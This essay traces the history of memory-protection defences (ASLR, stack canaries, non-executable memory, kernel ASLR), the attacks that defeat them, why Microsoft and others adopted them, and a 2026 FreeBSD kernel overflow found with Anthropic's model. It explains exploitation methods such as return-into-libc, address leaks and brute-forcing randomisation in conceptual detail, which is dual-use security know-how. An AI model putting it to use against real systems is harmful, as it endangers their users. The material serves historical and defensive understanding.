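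| Random bits | Average attempts, fixed layout | Average attempts, new layout each time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (32-bit PaX) | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 28 (libraries on 64-bit Linux) | 134,217,728 | 268,435,456 |

*ASLRn't*, zolutal's article about a later fault in Linux, gives the figure of 28 bits. At 300 attempts per second, an attacker would find the 16-bit layout in under two minutes on average if it stayed fixed. The 28-bit layout would take about five days if it stayed fixed and ten if it changed.

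Drawing a new layout after every attempt therefore only doubles the attacker's work, as adding one random bit would. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) concluded from this in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* that designers should add more bits instead of redrawing the layout more often. Their calculation assumes that the attacker has to guess a whole address at once. A new layout helps far more where an attacker can confirm a stored address byte by byte, as attackers can with canaries on a forking server.

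### The attack on Apache

Shacham and colleagues tested 16-bit randomisation on the Apache 1.3.29 web server, running on Linux with PaX's ASLR and non-executable memory. This version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one with a 64-byte buffer, modelled on a flaw in an Oracle module for Apache. Non-executable memory prevented them from running injected code, so they used return-into-libc.

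An ordinary return-into-libc attack on this system would have had to guess the addresses of both the library and the stack, because the library function must be given the address of the attacker's command, which is on the stack. The library address has 16 unknown bits and the stack address has 24, so guessing both at once means guessing 40 bits. Shacham and colleagues avoided guessing the 24 stack bits by using a pointer to their own input that Apache had already left on the stack.

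The attackers first overwrote the return address with a guess at the address of a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the worker process and closed the connection immediately. The main process replaced the worker using `fork`, so the new worker had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The attackers could then calculate the address of `system` and use the same overflow again to run their command.

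In ten trials by Shacham and colleagues, the search took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. Ten trials give only a rough average. At a steady speed, a search could take at most about twice the expected time, so either the speed varied considerably or the trials were luckier than usual.

A critic on the Dailydave security mailing list objected that the researchers had chosen unrealistically good conditions. They seemed to have attacked over a local network, and Apache allowed 150 simultaneous connections, which many other services would not. This is a fair criticism of the 216-second figure, but an attack a hundred times slower would still take only six hours. The critic's more serious objection was that the convenient pointer on the stack was peculiar to Apache. By Shacham and colleagues' own count, an attacker without that pointer would have to search the equivalent of at least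 25 bits, which would take more than a day at the same speed.

PaX's developers had recommended combining ASLR with a mechanism that detects and reacts to crashes, although PaX did not include one. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work, because an administrator could not diagnose the attack within 216 seconds, and a mechanism that shut the server down would let anyone take it offline by crashing it. If the mechanism tolerated nine crashes a minute, an attacker could make nine attempts a minute. But at that rate 32,768 attempts take two and a half days, which gives an administrator a reasonable chance to notice, so their argument is strongest for servers that nobody monitors.

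They concluded that on 32-bit machines, this randomisation did little more than slow worms down slightly. They expected 64-bit machines to have at least 32 random bits, enough to rule out guessing over a network because somebody would notice so many attempts.

### Too few bits on 64-bit systems

Current systems often use fewer than 32 bits of randomness to choose where code and data are loaded. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi et al., 2024) recorded where three desktop systems placed objects in memory over millions of program runs and thousands of restarts. It used these samples to estimate the entropy of each object's position, which measures in bits how hard the position is to predict.

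| System | Program's own code | C library or system libraries | When the system chooses the library address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17 | 28.9 | 28.8 | When a program starts |
| Linux 6.4 | 28.8 | 19.0 | When a program starts |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 | 19.0 | When the machine starts |
| macOS 13.4 on an Apple M1 | 11.6 | 12 to 16 | When the machine starts |

(The range for macOS libraries reflects a discrepancy in the paper, which gives 12.2 bits in the text and 15.6 in a table.)

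The C library on Linux lost almost ten bits of randomness between the two versions because of a change made for speed. From version 5.18, on several common file systems, Linux placed libraries of 2 megabytes or more at multiples of 2 megabytes so that the processor could handle them in larger units. Such an address ends in 21 zero bits instead of 12, leaving nine fewer to randomise. According to zolutal, 32-bit libraries of that size lost their randomisation completely.

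Binosi and colleagues tested 19 bits of randomness in practice by attacking an old version of `sudo`, a program that runs commands with root privileges. The overflow redirected a function pointer into the C library. Linux chose a new random layout for each attempt, so they expected to need 2¹⁹ = 524,288 attempts on average. Over 500 successful attacks, they averaged 555,765 attempts, which took 33 minutes. With eight copies of the exploit running at once, the first succeeded after about four minutes.

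The C library probably gained nothing in return. Weimer (2024), in *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch*, pointed out that each of its parts was smaller than 2 megabytes, too small for the processor to use the larger units. The message he was answering, archived by Openwall, reported that the official fix seemed to help only 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels. Aquini, in *allow for the maximum number of bits for randomizing mmap_base by default*, proposed a Linux patch that would let whoever builds the kernel choose the largest number of random bits the processor allows. *LIPPEN* (2026), a paper on encrypting pointers, still puts conventional ASLR at 19 to 28 random bits.

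Attackers can also improve their chance of guessing an address by filling memory with copies of the data they need. In 2023, researchers exploited an overflow in the Linux program loader that let them change where a program looked for its libraries. They needed the address of a short text stored among the program's settings on the stack, so they filled the roughly 6 megabytes Linux allows for these settings with copies of it. Binosi and colleagues calculate that this raised the chance of success to 1 in 4,096 per attempt, so at 300 attempts per second the attack would take about 14 seconds.

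### Code that stays at a fixed address

An attacker does not need to guess where the libraries are if the program's own code contains enough gadgets and always loads at the same address. Compilers traditionally produced programs that ran correctly only at one address. Developers have to compile a program as position-independent code so that the kernel can load it at any address. One old library or program file that they have not rebuilt this way can be enough for an attack.

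*HAVE* (2026), a paper on testing exploits against simulated copies of computer systems, reports that a stack overflow succeeded every time without protections. It succeeded in 20 percent of attempts when the program had a canary but its code stayed at a fixed address. With position-independent code and a read-only table of library addresses, it failed in all 100 attempts, though the true success rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent. The experiment also changed two protections at once, so ASLR may not account for the whole drop.

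Choosing addresses only when the machine starts has a similar weakness. On Windows and macOS, system libraries are at the same addresses in every program until the next restart. Someone who can already run a program on the machine can read the addresses from that program and use them to attack a more privileged one, however many random bits the system used to choose them. An attacker elsewhere on the network still has to guess the addresses, but they stay the same between guesses until the machine restarts.

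### One leaked address

The kernel shifts a whole area by a single random number, so one leaked address reveals every other address in that area, no matter how many random bits the number has. Suppose `system` lies 200,000 bytes below another function in the same version of the C library. An attacker who learns the other function's address can subtract 200,000 to get the address of `system`, without guessing or crashing the program.

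PaX's developers foresaw that bugs that only let an attacker read memory might become useful against ASLR, though nobody had considered such bugs very serious. A common example is the format string bug, in which a program uses an attacker's text as a template for printing and so can print the contents of its own stack. In the *HAVE* experiments, an exploit of such a bug still succeeded in 33 percent of attempts against the fully randomised program, but it took 71 milliseconds instead of 9.

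A leaked address in one memory area can also help an attacker locate another. On Linux, the heap starts a limited random distance after the program's code. Binosi and colleagues found that an attacker who knows a heap address has only about 13 bits of the code's address left to guess, instead of 28.8. That leaves about 8,000 positions, which take about half a minute to try. Earlier versions of Linux placed the program and its libraries a fixed distance apart, and *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (2016) lists an attack that used this to defeat ASLR in less than a second.

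Leaks can occur without an obvious memory error. Red Hot Cyber's *Google Project Zero Researcher Reveals How to Bypass ASLR* (2025) reports a method for macOS and iOS that may work against services that accept untrusted data, rebuild it as objects in memory and send the result back.

Moving individual functions or pages separately would limit what an attacker can learn from one address. Shacham and colleagues thought this worthwhile against attacks that need several functions, but it does not protect a single function whose address the attacker can guess. Separate placement also makes it harder for programs to share one copy of a library. An attacker who can read memory repeatedly can still search it for gadgets.

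### Why ASLR and non-executable memory need each other

An attacker who knows the addresses can reuse existing code even if data is not executable. If addresses are random but data is executable, the attacker can inject code and make it easy to hit by filling a large region with do-nothing instructions that lead to it, as Aleph One did on a smaller scale.

On 32-bit PaX, the random part of the stack's address covered a range of 256 megabytes, and a program's stack could typically grow to 8 megabytes. An attacker who filled the whole stack would have only 256 ÷ 8 = 32 positions to try, despite the 24 random bits. Most overflows don't let an attacker write nearly that much, but many random bits may still add little protection when any of many addresses will do. With non-executable memory, however, an attacker has to find existing code, and a gadget works only at its exact address.

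Non-executable memory does not stop an attacker from reusing a library's code. ASLR makes up for this weakness only while the library's address remains secret, because the attacker can reuse the code again once a leak reveals the address.

### Randomising the kernel

An overflow in the kernel can give an attacker control of the whole machine, so many systems also randomise the kernel's addresses, which is called kernel ASLR, or KASLR. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) reports that the position of the Linux kernel's code has at most nine random bits, or 512 possibilities. This small range can still be useful because a wrong guess often crashes the machine, which leaves the attacker few attempts.

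An attacker who can already run a program on the machine may not have to guess addresses. The processor handles an address measurably faster if it has recently stored that address's translation, and attackers have used such timing differences to locate the kernel without crashing it.

*defeating kaslr by doing nothing at all* (Google Project Zero, 2025) describes a simpler weakness in Android phones. Linux maps all physical memory into one continuous block of kernel addresses, called the linear map, so each piece of kernel data has a second address there. On 64-bit Arm processors this block always starts at the same address. The kernel's developers wanted to leave room for memory added while the system is running, and decided that combining this with randomisation was not worth the work.

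Google's Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same place in physical memory every time they start. The researcher could therefore calculate the second address of any kernel data with simple arithmetic, and on a Pixel 9 the address was still correct after a restart. The kernel's code is not executable at these addresses, so the method does not supply gadgets. But the kernel's data is writable there, and attackers on Linux often want only to read and change that data.

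Some other phones, such as Samsung's S25, load the kernel at a random physical address. To test what an attacker could still predict on such phones, the researcher restarted a Samsung S23 100 times and each time ran a program that requested about 5 gigabytes of memory. The program received some of the same physical pages every time. An attacker could fill those pages with false kernel data and know in advance where the kernel would find it.

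The Linux kernel and Pixel teams told the researcher that this was intended behaviour. A later version of a patch series listed by syzbot, an automated system for testing the Linux kernel, would remove the second address of the kernel's data on Arm.

Project Zero considers KASLR unreliable against attackers who can already run code on a device, but still important against remote attackers, who have fewer ways to discover an address. At the time of the article, neither Project Zero nor Google's threat intelligence group had seen a real attack on Android that used hardware timing to locate the kernel. The fixed addresses therefore matter even if timing attacks are possible in principle, because an attacker who knows them doesn't need to get a timing attack working.

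## How the protections became standard

By the end of 2001, anyone could download working versions of stack canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR. Few people did, because using them required recompiling programs or patching the kernel. The protections reached ordinary users only when operating system makers turned them on by default.

The table shows how long that took. It counts only Windows and the standard Linux kernel as widely used.

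| Protection | First public version | First default use in a widely used system | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | December 1997, StackGuard | April 2003, Windows Server 2003 | About 5 |
| Non-executable stack | January 1997, for Solaris | August 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 | About 7½ |
| Non-executable stack and heap | Late 2000, PaX | August 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 | About 4 |
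| ASLR | July 2001, PaX | June 2005, Linux 2.6.12 | About 4 |

These lags understate how long vendors took to provide full protection, because some of the defaults were partial. Service Pack 2, an update to Windows XP, made data non-executable only for Windows's own programs, and only on processors with an NX bit. Linux 2.6.12 had a weaker form of ASLR than PaX did.

Smaller operating systems generally adopted the protections sooner. Cowan's group maintained StackGuard from 1998 to 2003 for Immunix, its own Linux distribution. OpenBSD 3.3 turned on W^X and ProPolice, which uses canaries, about a week after Windows Server 2003 came out, so it did not adopt canaries before Microsoft. OpenBSD was ahead of Microsoft with ASLR, which it turned on by default in version 3.4 in November 2003, but it did not randomise the position of a program's own code until 2008.

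The main Linux distributions had to wait for gcc to include stack protection. Its developers did not adopt StackGuard despite a proposal in 2003. Version 4.1 included Red Hat's rewrite of ProPolice, and Fedora and Ubuntu began building most or all of their packages with that protection in 2006. Arch Linux did so in 2011.

Microsoft added ASLR in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007. Apple brought it to the iPhone with iOS 4.3 in March 2011, nearly ten years after PaX introduced it, and extended it to the kernel in iOS 6.

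### Three worms and their patches

Microsoft's decisions matter most here because its systems ran on most personal computers. Between 2001 and 2003, three worms spread through overflows in its software, and Microsoft had published a patch before each one appeared.

| Worm | Software with the overflow | Patch | Outbreak | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Indexing component of the IIS web server | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 |
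| Slammer | SQL Server 2000 database | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | Windows's remote procedure call service | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |

Microsoft (2001) "strongly" urged every web server administrator to install the Code Red patch immediately. The flaw let an attacker run code with Local System rights, which give full control of a Windows machine. CERT/CC (2001) noted that the worm existed only in memory, so restarting a server removed it, but an unpatched server would very likely be infected again. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, put the number of machines infected on 19 July alone at more than 359,000, above the early count of 250,000.

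Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its network connection allowed, without waiting for replies, and the worm reached over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues counted nearly 75,000 infected machines, which they regarded as a lower bound. The worm's traffic overloaded networks, though it did not delete or steal anything. Airlines cancelled flights, and cash machines failed, as did data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle.

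Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond to threats of this speed and that defences against worms had to be automatic, by which they meant tools that detect a worm and react to it, not compilers. Yet administrators had had six months to install the patch. Redmond Channel Partner's *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (2003) adds that Microsoft was by then recommending a newer patch from October 2002, so administrators had had two chances to protect their machines.

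Blaster could infect an unpatched machine without any further mistake by the user. It exploited a flaw in Windows itself that Microsoft (2003) had rated critical. An account in ACM Queue describes a company whose security team had been expecting such a worm. Most of the machines on the company's internal network still lacked the patch when Blaster arrived, 26 days after Microsoft's bulletin.

These later worms exposed a weakness in relying on patches, which had seemed to be enough after the Morris worm. The patches existed, but hundreds of thousands of machines did not have them.

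### From the memo to Service Pack 2

In 2001 Michael Howard belonged to a small Microsoft group that helped individual Windows teams make their features more secure. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), he recalls that this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". Teams kept asking the same questions, so he and David LeBlanc put the answers into a book, *Writing Secure Code*.

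Code Red and another worm, Nimda, arrived while they were writing it. According to Howard, the two worms made some customers reconsider using Microsoft's web server, and led the C++ compiler team to consider how to add more defences to compiled code automatically. That autumn the team behind .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, found enough security flaws that the company stopped development to train its staff and look for more. In December Howard spent two hours explaining such flaws to Bill Gates. Craig Mundie, who reported to Gates, was already planning a programme for the whole company.

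Bill Gates announced Microsoft's new emphasis on security to all employees on 15 January 2002 in an email titled "Trustworthy computing". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. His main reason was that customers would not adopt .NET or other Microsoft products unless they trusted them. He also cited the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and that year's well-publicised computer viruses. He told staff to "choose security" when they had to decide between adding a feature and fixing a security problem.

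In this email, Gates praised the teams who worked around the clock on fixes and said he wanted customers to receive the fixes automatically. He also wanted developers to have better training, careful reviews and tools for writing secure code, so that there would be fewer flaws to fix. He did not ask for generic mitigations, which would make a flaw harder to exploit once it had shipped. Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, criticized patching more sharply that month. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quotes him as saying that Microsoft had patched whichever program was at fault and never reconsidered the architecture that left it open to attack.

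The programme led to a review of the Windows code, and Windows Server 2003 was the first version released afterwards, according to Directions on Microsoft (2004). It was also the first version that Microsoft built with canaries. Windows XP, which ran on most new home computers, had gone on sale before the review, so it benefited from neither.

Todd Wanke, who managed Windows XP Service Pack 2, said in a December 2004 interview published in Paul Thurrott's *Programming Windows* that the original plan was only to switch on XP's firewall, which blocks incoming connections the user has not requested. Wanke expected this to take three months. Then 30 to 40 people, about half of them executives, met several times to list the problems they could solve soon and those that would take longer. The project grew to more than a year. Datamation reported that Microsoft took developers off Longhorn, the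 next version of Windows, to work on it.

Wanke remembered that Slammer and Blaster had "just hit" when the plan began, and dated an early conversation to June or July 2003, but Blaster did not appear until August. Either the conversation was later than he thought, or the plan began before Blaster and was prompted only by Slammer and the further exploits he mentions. Blaster certainly added pressure. Within days of its appearance, Microsoft planned to change the firewall setting on new copies of XP, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

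The firewall, not memory protection, remained the main feature of Windows XP Service Pack 2. A preview, Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2 to Come Late in First Half 2004* (2003), mentions non-executable memory only briefly, after pop-up blocking. The firewall was also a generic protection, since it could keep a worm like Blaster from reaching a home computer even if nobody knew which service had a flaw.

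### What a protection needs to become a default

A specialist who compiles a mail server with StackGuard can accept some slowness and repair whatever breaks, but a company that changes millions of computers overnight has less freedom to do either.

To become a default, a protection had to have little effect on speed, and none that did slowed ordinary programs by more than a few percent. StackGuard's slower MemGuard variant and the original version of control-flow integrity both slowed programs by much more. Even PaX's non-executable pages were hard to get adopted until processors could provide the same protection with almost no slowdown.

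A protection also has to work without changes to source code. Canaries require recompiling, and Microsoft could recompile Windows but not other companies' programs. It made canaries easier to adopt by having its C++ compiler add them by default from 2005. Lee Holmes, a security architect at Microsoft, credits this approach with letting ordinary developers block whole classes of exploits by setting "a few switches".

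Non-executable memory also depended on new hardware. Windows had always required programs that generated code to mark the memory holding it as executable, but PC processors didn't enforce this, so programs that skipped the step still ran. Microsoft's *Just follow the rules and nobody gets hurt* (November 2003) warned programmers that the next service pack would enforce the rule "now that processors exist that support it".

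Programs that had broken the rule harmlessly for years would therefore start to crash. This condition was the hardest for Microsoft to meet. OpenBSD's developers maintained the source code of their entire system and could correct it all in one release, but Microsoft's customers ran a wide range of programs and hardware drivers from other companies, some of which no longer existed.

Service Pack 2 would protect Windows users as a whole only if most of them installed it quickly, but people put off updates that may break their software (Directions on Microsoft, 2003). Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, decided to accept some breakage. His team recalled in the interview quoted in Microsoft's *WinXP SP2* (2005) that he wanted to "break everything once" and fix the problem properly. One team member disliked shims, small workarounds that each keep a single old program running, and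 asked colleagues who proposed one to look for a change to Windows itself instead.

### DEP for Windows's own programs only

Microsoft was much more cautious with DEP. In *Part 3* of its guide to the service pack, Andersen and Abella (2004) described the problems Microsoft expected. Programs that generate code while they run, as many language runtimes do, would crash unless they marked that code as executable. Other programs that kept small pieces of code among their data would fail for the same reason.

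Drivers were a less obvious problem. On 32-bit Windows, the NX bit works only when the processor is in a mode called Physical Address Extension, designed for machines with more than 4 gigabytes of memory. In this mode, each page-table entry is 64 bits long instead of 32. Drivers that edited the table directly but were written for 32-bit entries could make the whole system unstable. Other drivers could not handle memory addresses above 4 gigabytes. Some computers Microsoft tested would not start in this mode.

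Microsoft made XP ignore any memory above 4 gigabytes because some drivers might not handle the higher addresses. Owners of machines with more memory therefore could not use the excess.

For programs, Microsoft offered four settings:

| Setting | What DEP covers |
|---|---|
| OptIn (the default) | Windows's own system programs, and any others that ask for it |
| OptOut | Every program except those the administrator lists |
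| AlwaysOn | Every program, without exceptions |
| AlwaysOff | Nothing |

An overflow in another company's media player or mail program was therefore as exploitable as before, even on a new processor, unless the developer or the user had enabled DEP for that program. Microsoft's own .NET Framework needed an update before programs that relied on it could benefit from DEP. For users who chose OptOut, the service pack included a shim named DisableNX that turned DEP off for a single program, the kind of fix the team had wanted to avoid.

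Windows Vista handled ASLR the same way, moving only programs and libraries whose developers had marked them as safe to move. This was probably the right choice for Microsoft at the time, because many firms would have refused the update, including its firewall, if a default setting had broken their accounting software. But it gave the least protection to third-party software, whose flaws Microsoft could not fix itself. Microsoft later reported that it had distributed Service Pack 2 to over 170 million customers, but that figure does not measure how many people's programs had non-executable memory.

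### Whether demonstrations caused the change

By one account, defenders eventually became convinced that patching was hopeless because published exploits repeatedly showed that overflows led to a takeover. Adam Shostack offers a version of this account on the Shostack + Friends Blog, where he argues that open discussion put the defences into compilers and operating systems.

There is fairly good evidence that attacks influenced the people who built the first protections. Cowan's group cited continuing attacks as a reason for StackGuard and tested it against published exploits. Solar Designer wrote exploits himself, including the ones that got around his own patch. Wojtczuk showed why making only the stack non-executable was not enough, and PaX's developers later extended the protection to all data, though it is less clear whether his attack prompted their work.

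Demonstrations were not enough to make vendors act. If they had been, Microsoft should have adopted generic mitigations by about 1998, two years after Aleph One's tutorial, but it spent the next three years issuing patches for individual bugs.

Costly worms fit Microsoft's timing much better, and participants cite them. Howard connects the compiler team's interest to Code Red and Nimda, and Wanke begins with Slammer and Blaster. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) traces Gates's email to Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", although "I Love You" spread by email attachment rather than through an overflow. These accounts are recollections, and the two from Microsoft's anniversaries are celebratory. Howard was describing a team he did not belong to, but he had no obvious reason to invent the link between the worms and the compiler.

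Worms alone did not make the protections standard. The Morris worm disrupted a large part of the internet in 1988, but the response was patches and a coordination centre rather than generic protections. In 2001 Microsoft had paying customers who could switch to competitors, and it could draw on designs that did not exist in 1988. Worms also do not explain adoption outside Microsoft, since Code Red, Slammer and Blaster attacked only Microsoft's software. OpenBSD still made all three protections standard in 2003, and the main Linux distributions followed soon after.

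The slowdown caused by each protection explains some of the adoption dates but not others. Windows began using the NX bit sixteen months after the first x86 processors with one went on sale, which is quick for a change of this size, and Microsoft cited the new processors as its reason. Canaries also came to slow programs less, as later designs left them out of functions that did not need them. But neither canaries nor ASLR depended on new hardware, and a vendor willing to accept the slowdown could have shipped canaries in 1998.

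The work of independent developers may be the most underrated reason the protections became standard. Before any large vendor committed to the protections, a handful of people had found out how much overhead each one added, which programs it broke and how attackers would respond. PaX's developers regard DEP as a late copy of their work. Nobody at Microsoft seems to have confirmed that, though Holmes names StackGuard and ProPolice alongside Microsoft's canary as the early protections that the industry explored. A working prototype did not ensure adoption, however. Solar Designer's patch never entered the standard Linux kernel, and gcc had no canary until eight years after StackGuard.

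These causes were also connected. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, reports that part of Slammer's code came from a published exploit, so one of the most expensive worms was partly built from a demonstration. The independent developers were also responding to demonstrations.

Repeated demonstrations alone did not persuade Microsoft, the largest vendor, to adopt the protections. The most plausible explanation is that the demonstrations led to prototypes, the worms gave Microsoft a commercial reason to want them, and the availability of cheap hardware determined when non-executable memory could be a default.

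The order of events can rule out some causes, but it can't show how much each of the remaining ones contributed. Code Red came too late to have prompted StackGuard or PaX, and Blaster struck after Windows Server 2003 had shipped with canaries. By the summer of 2003, Microsoft had seen years of published exploits and two very expensive worms. Tested prototypes were available to study, and processors with an NX bit were on sale. Any one of these might have been unnecessary, but there is no way to rerun events without it to check.

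## What the protections changed, and where they still fail

Attackers exploited 70 flaws in Microsoft software that let them run code remotely in 2010, and 20 in 2013. Microsoft compiled both figures from the attacks it knew about, and attributed the fall to the mitigations in Windows and to changes in the market for information about flaws. The numbers are not exact, since another Microsoft study, published in 2013, put the figure for 2010 at 66.

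That study also sorted the exploited flaws by type. Stack corruption, which includes the overflows that canaries detect, had once been the type attackers exploited most, but it had become rare and use-after-free errors had taken its place. In a use-after-free, a program releases a block of heap memory but later uses a pointer to it, when the block may hold data that the attacker supplied. A canary doesn't detect this because the program doesn't write past the end of a buffer on the stack.

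Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, said in an article that Vulners reposted that the company had seen no stack corruption exploits in 2014. He credited both the mitigations and Microsoft's development process, which he thought had removed many such bugs before release. Attackers had turned to use-after-free errors and return-oriented programming. In a later talk, *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, Miller (2019) described a move over two decades from easily exploited stack overruns to complex and expensive chains of several exploits.

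Programmers were still making memory errors. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) cites another of Miller's talks for the finding that about 70 percent of the flaws the company fixed and assigned CVE numbers were still memory corruption in C and C++ code. The main change was in how often, and how, attackers exploited such errors.

Szekeres and colleagues were gloomier in their 2013 survey, concluding that real exploits could defeat every protection then in general use and that stricter ones had too much overhead. In their experience, a defence that slowed programs by more than roughly 10 percent seldom reached ordinary users. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's figures, because Microsoft counted known successful attacks, while Szekeres and colleagues asked whether a capable attacker could succeed.

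More recent data fit this pattern. In April 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported 75 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2024 before a fix was available. Use-after-free was still among the most common types. So was command injection, which memory protections do not prevent because the program itself passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command.

### What the counts leave out

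These counts include a flaw only if somebody notices an attack, identifies the flaw it used and reports it, so nobody knows how many exploits went undetected. If attackers had still exploited 70 flaws in 2013, defenders would have had to miss 50 of them to count only 20. That seems like a lot, but defenders may well have been missing more over time. Of 16 exploited flaws that Microsoft examined from January 2012 to February 2014, attackers first used 9 against specific targets, and attempts at mass exploitation came months after the fixes. An attack on a few chosen victims is much easier to overlook than a worm. So if mitigations made exploits more expensive, and attackers therefore used them more sparingly, the count fell partly because defenders detected a smaller share of the exploited flaws.

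The Microsoft counts are also the company's assessment of its own work, and they cover only its own products. If an attacker gave up on Windows and went after another company's browser plug-in, the counts would have shown an improvement. They also measure the number of flaws rather than the number of victims, and criminals could buy ready-made kits that used one flaw against large numbers of people.

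The change in the type of flaw is better evidence that the protections worked than the fall in the total. The same investigators recorded both stack corruption and use-after-free, so poor detection could explain the shift only if stack exploits had become harder to notice than the rest. That seems unlikely, because defenders knew stack exploits best. The shift still doesn't show how much canaries contributed. Stack overflows are among the easier errors for a reviewer or a tool to find, so Microsoft may have removed more of them than of other kinds.

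### A stack overflow in FreeBSD without a canary

Stack overflows had not disappeared. In March 2026, one turned up in the kernel of FreeBSD, a free operating system. The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, affected every supported version and was in the code that lets FreeBSD's file server check users through Kerberos, a widely used login system. FreeBSD (2026) noted that a kernel was vulnerable only if it had loaded the module containing that code. The module is not loaded by default.

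Before the server accepts a request, one function verifies the signature on it. To do so, it rebuilds the request's header in a buffer on the stack. The sizes below come from *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, a report that the AI company Anthropic sent to FreeBSD.

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Size of the buffer | 128 |
| Fixed header fields, written first | 32 |
| Room left for the user's credential | 96 |
| Longest credential the server accepts | 400 |
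| Overflow | 304 |

The server checked the credential's length against the protocol's 400-byte limit rather than the space available in this buffer. It also copied the credential before verifying the signature, so an attacker did not need a valid one.

The classic attack needs four conditions, and the FreeBSD kernel had a protection in place against only some of them.

| Condition | Protection that removes it | In this part of the FreeBSD kernel |
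|---|---|---|
| A write past the end of the buffer | Memory safety | Absent, since the kernel is written in C |
| An unnoticed change to the return address | Stack canary | Switched on, but not in this function |
| A predictable address | ASLR | Absent, since the kernel always loads at the same address |
| Data that runs as code | Non-executable memory | Sidestepped by reusing the kernel's own code |

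The vulnerable function had no canary because FreeBSD compiled its kernel with `-fstack-protector`, which adds canaries to functions with character arrays. The programmer had declared this buffer as an array of 32 four-byte integers, presumably because the protocol writes its fields in four-byte units. The compiler went by the declared type, even though the buffer received bytes from the network just as a character array would have. The stricter `-fstack-protector-strong` would have added a canary.

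Sources disagree about whether an attacker needed an account on the network to exploit the flaw. Ryan A. (2026), in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)*, wrote that the attacker needed a valid Kerberos ticket, which requires such an account. Anthropic reported a working attack without a ticket, and FreeBSD's advisory contains both versions. The developer who fixed the flaw, markj (2026), described the attacker as unauthenticated in *rpcsec_gss*. A demonstrated attack without a ticket is stronger evidence than a statement that one is necessary. Ryan A.'s test system had Kerberos fully set up, so his exploit could have depended on a ticket that the flaw itself did not require.

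The fix made the server check that the credential fits in the buffer before copying it. Anthropic had suggested enlarging the buffer instead. Both approaches work, and both would still work if someone later raised the 400-byte limit; Anthropic's version calculated the buffer's size from that limit. Neither protects other integer arrays in the kernel.

### MIT's correction of 2007

Tenable Network Security had already reported the same mistake in July 2007, as a stack overflow in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's version of Kerberos, and MIT had corrected it by September. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) quotes the faulty line of code. The line uses the same copying instruction and variable names as the one in FreeBSD, in a function whose name differs by a few letters. The only limit on the length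 was again 400 bytes.

The lines dated 2007 and 2026 almost certainly have a common source, because two programmers are unlikely to have independently written the same line with the same buffer and the same omission. The security blog flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) traces both to code written at the University of Michigan in 2000, though no other account seems to give that history.

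Anthropic dates the flaw to 3 November 2008, when FreeBSD added this code to its kernel. The MIT flaw, which was the same mistake, had become public nearly fourteen months earlier and had already been corrected. The mistake stayed in FreeBSD's kernel for more than 17 years.

This is a worse failure of patching than the one in the NCSA web server, where the next hole was in the same program and one determined person reading the code could find it. A patch corrects only one copy of the code. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) lists fixes to two packages, MIT's Kerberos and a separate library, so people traced the flaw beyond the program where Tenable found it. But nobody traced it as far as the FreeBSD developers who used similar code the following year, and no one had the job of doing so.

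A generic mitigation doesn't depend on anyone knowing where code came from, so in principle a canary would have covered the FreeBSD copy from the first day. It failed because the rule for choosing which functions to protect was a guess about where overflows occur, made to save time, and it excluded this function.

### How much Mythos Preview contributed

FreeBSD credited the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Carlini is a security researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of language models. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and used the flaw as one of its main examples of what the model could do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model went through hundreds of files over several hours, found the flaw and built a working exploit, with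 no human help after the first request.

Carlini himself was surprised by the flaw. He wrote to FreeBSD that he had checked it and reproduced the attack, but that "this feels like something that would have been caught".

The sharpest criticism came from flyingpenguin, who argued that the model had merely retrieved the answer, because its training data would have included MIT's correction. That is possible, but the blog's only evidence is that the correction exists. The general worry is sound, since Carlini and colleagues mention that in a few tests on older Linux flaws the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit them. But recognising an old mistake in a new place would still have been useful here, because nobody had managed to do that since 2008.

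Another objection concerns the word "autonomously". Carlini told the blogger by email that he had written the scaffold, the software that runs the model and assigns it files to examine. He had built it for Linux, substituted FreeBSD and started it, and later gave the model a second scaffold for writing exploits. A person therefore chose the target and supplied the tools, but the model did the work within those limits by itself. This matches a close reading of the original description, though many readers probably took it to mean more.

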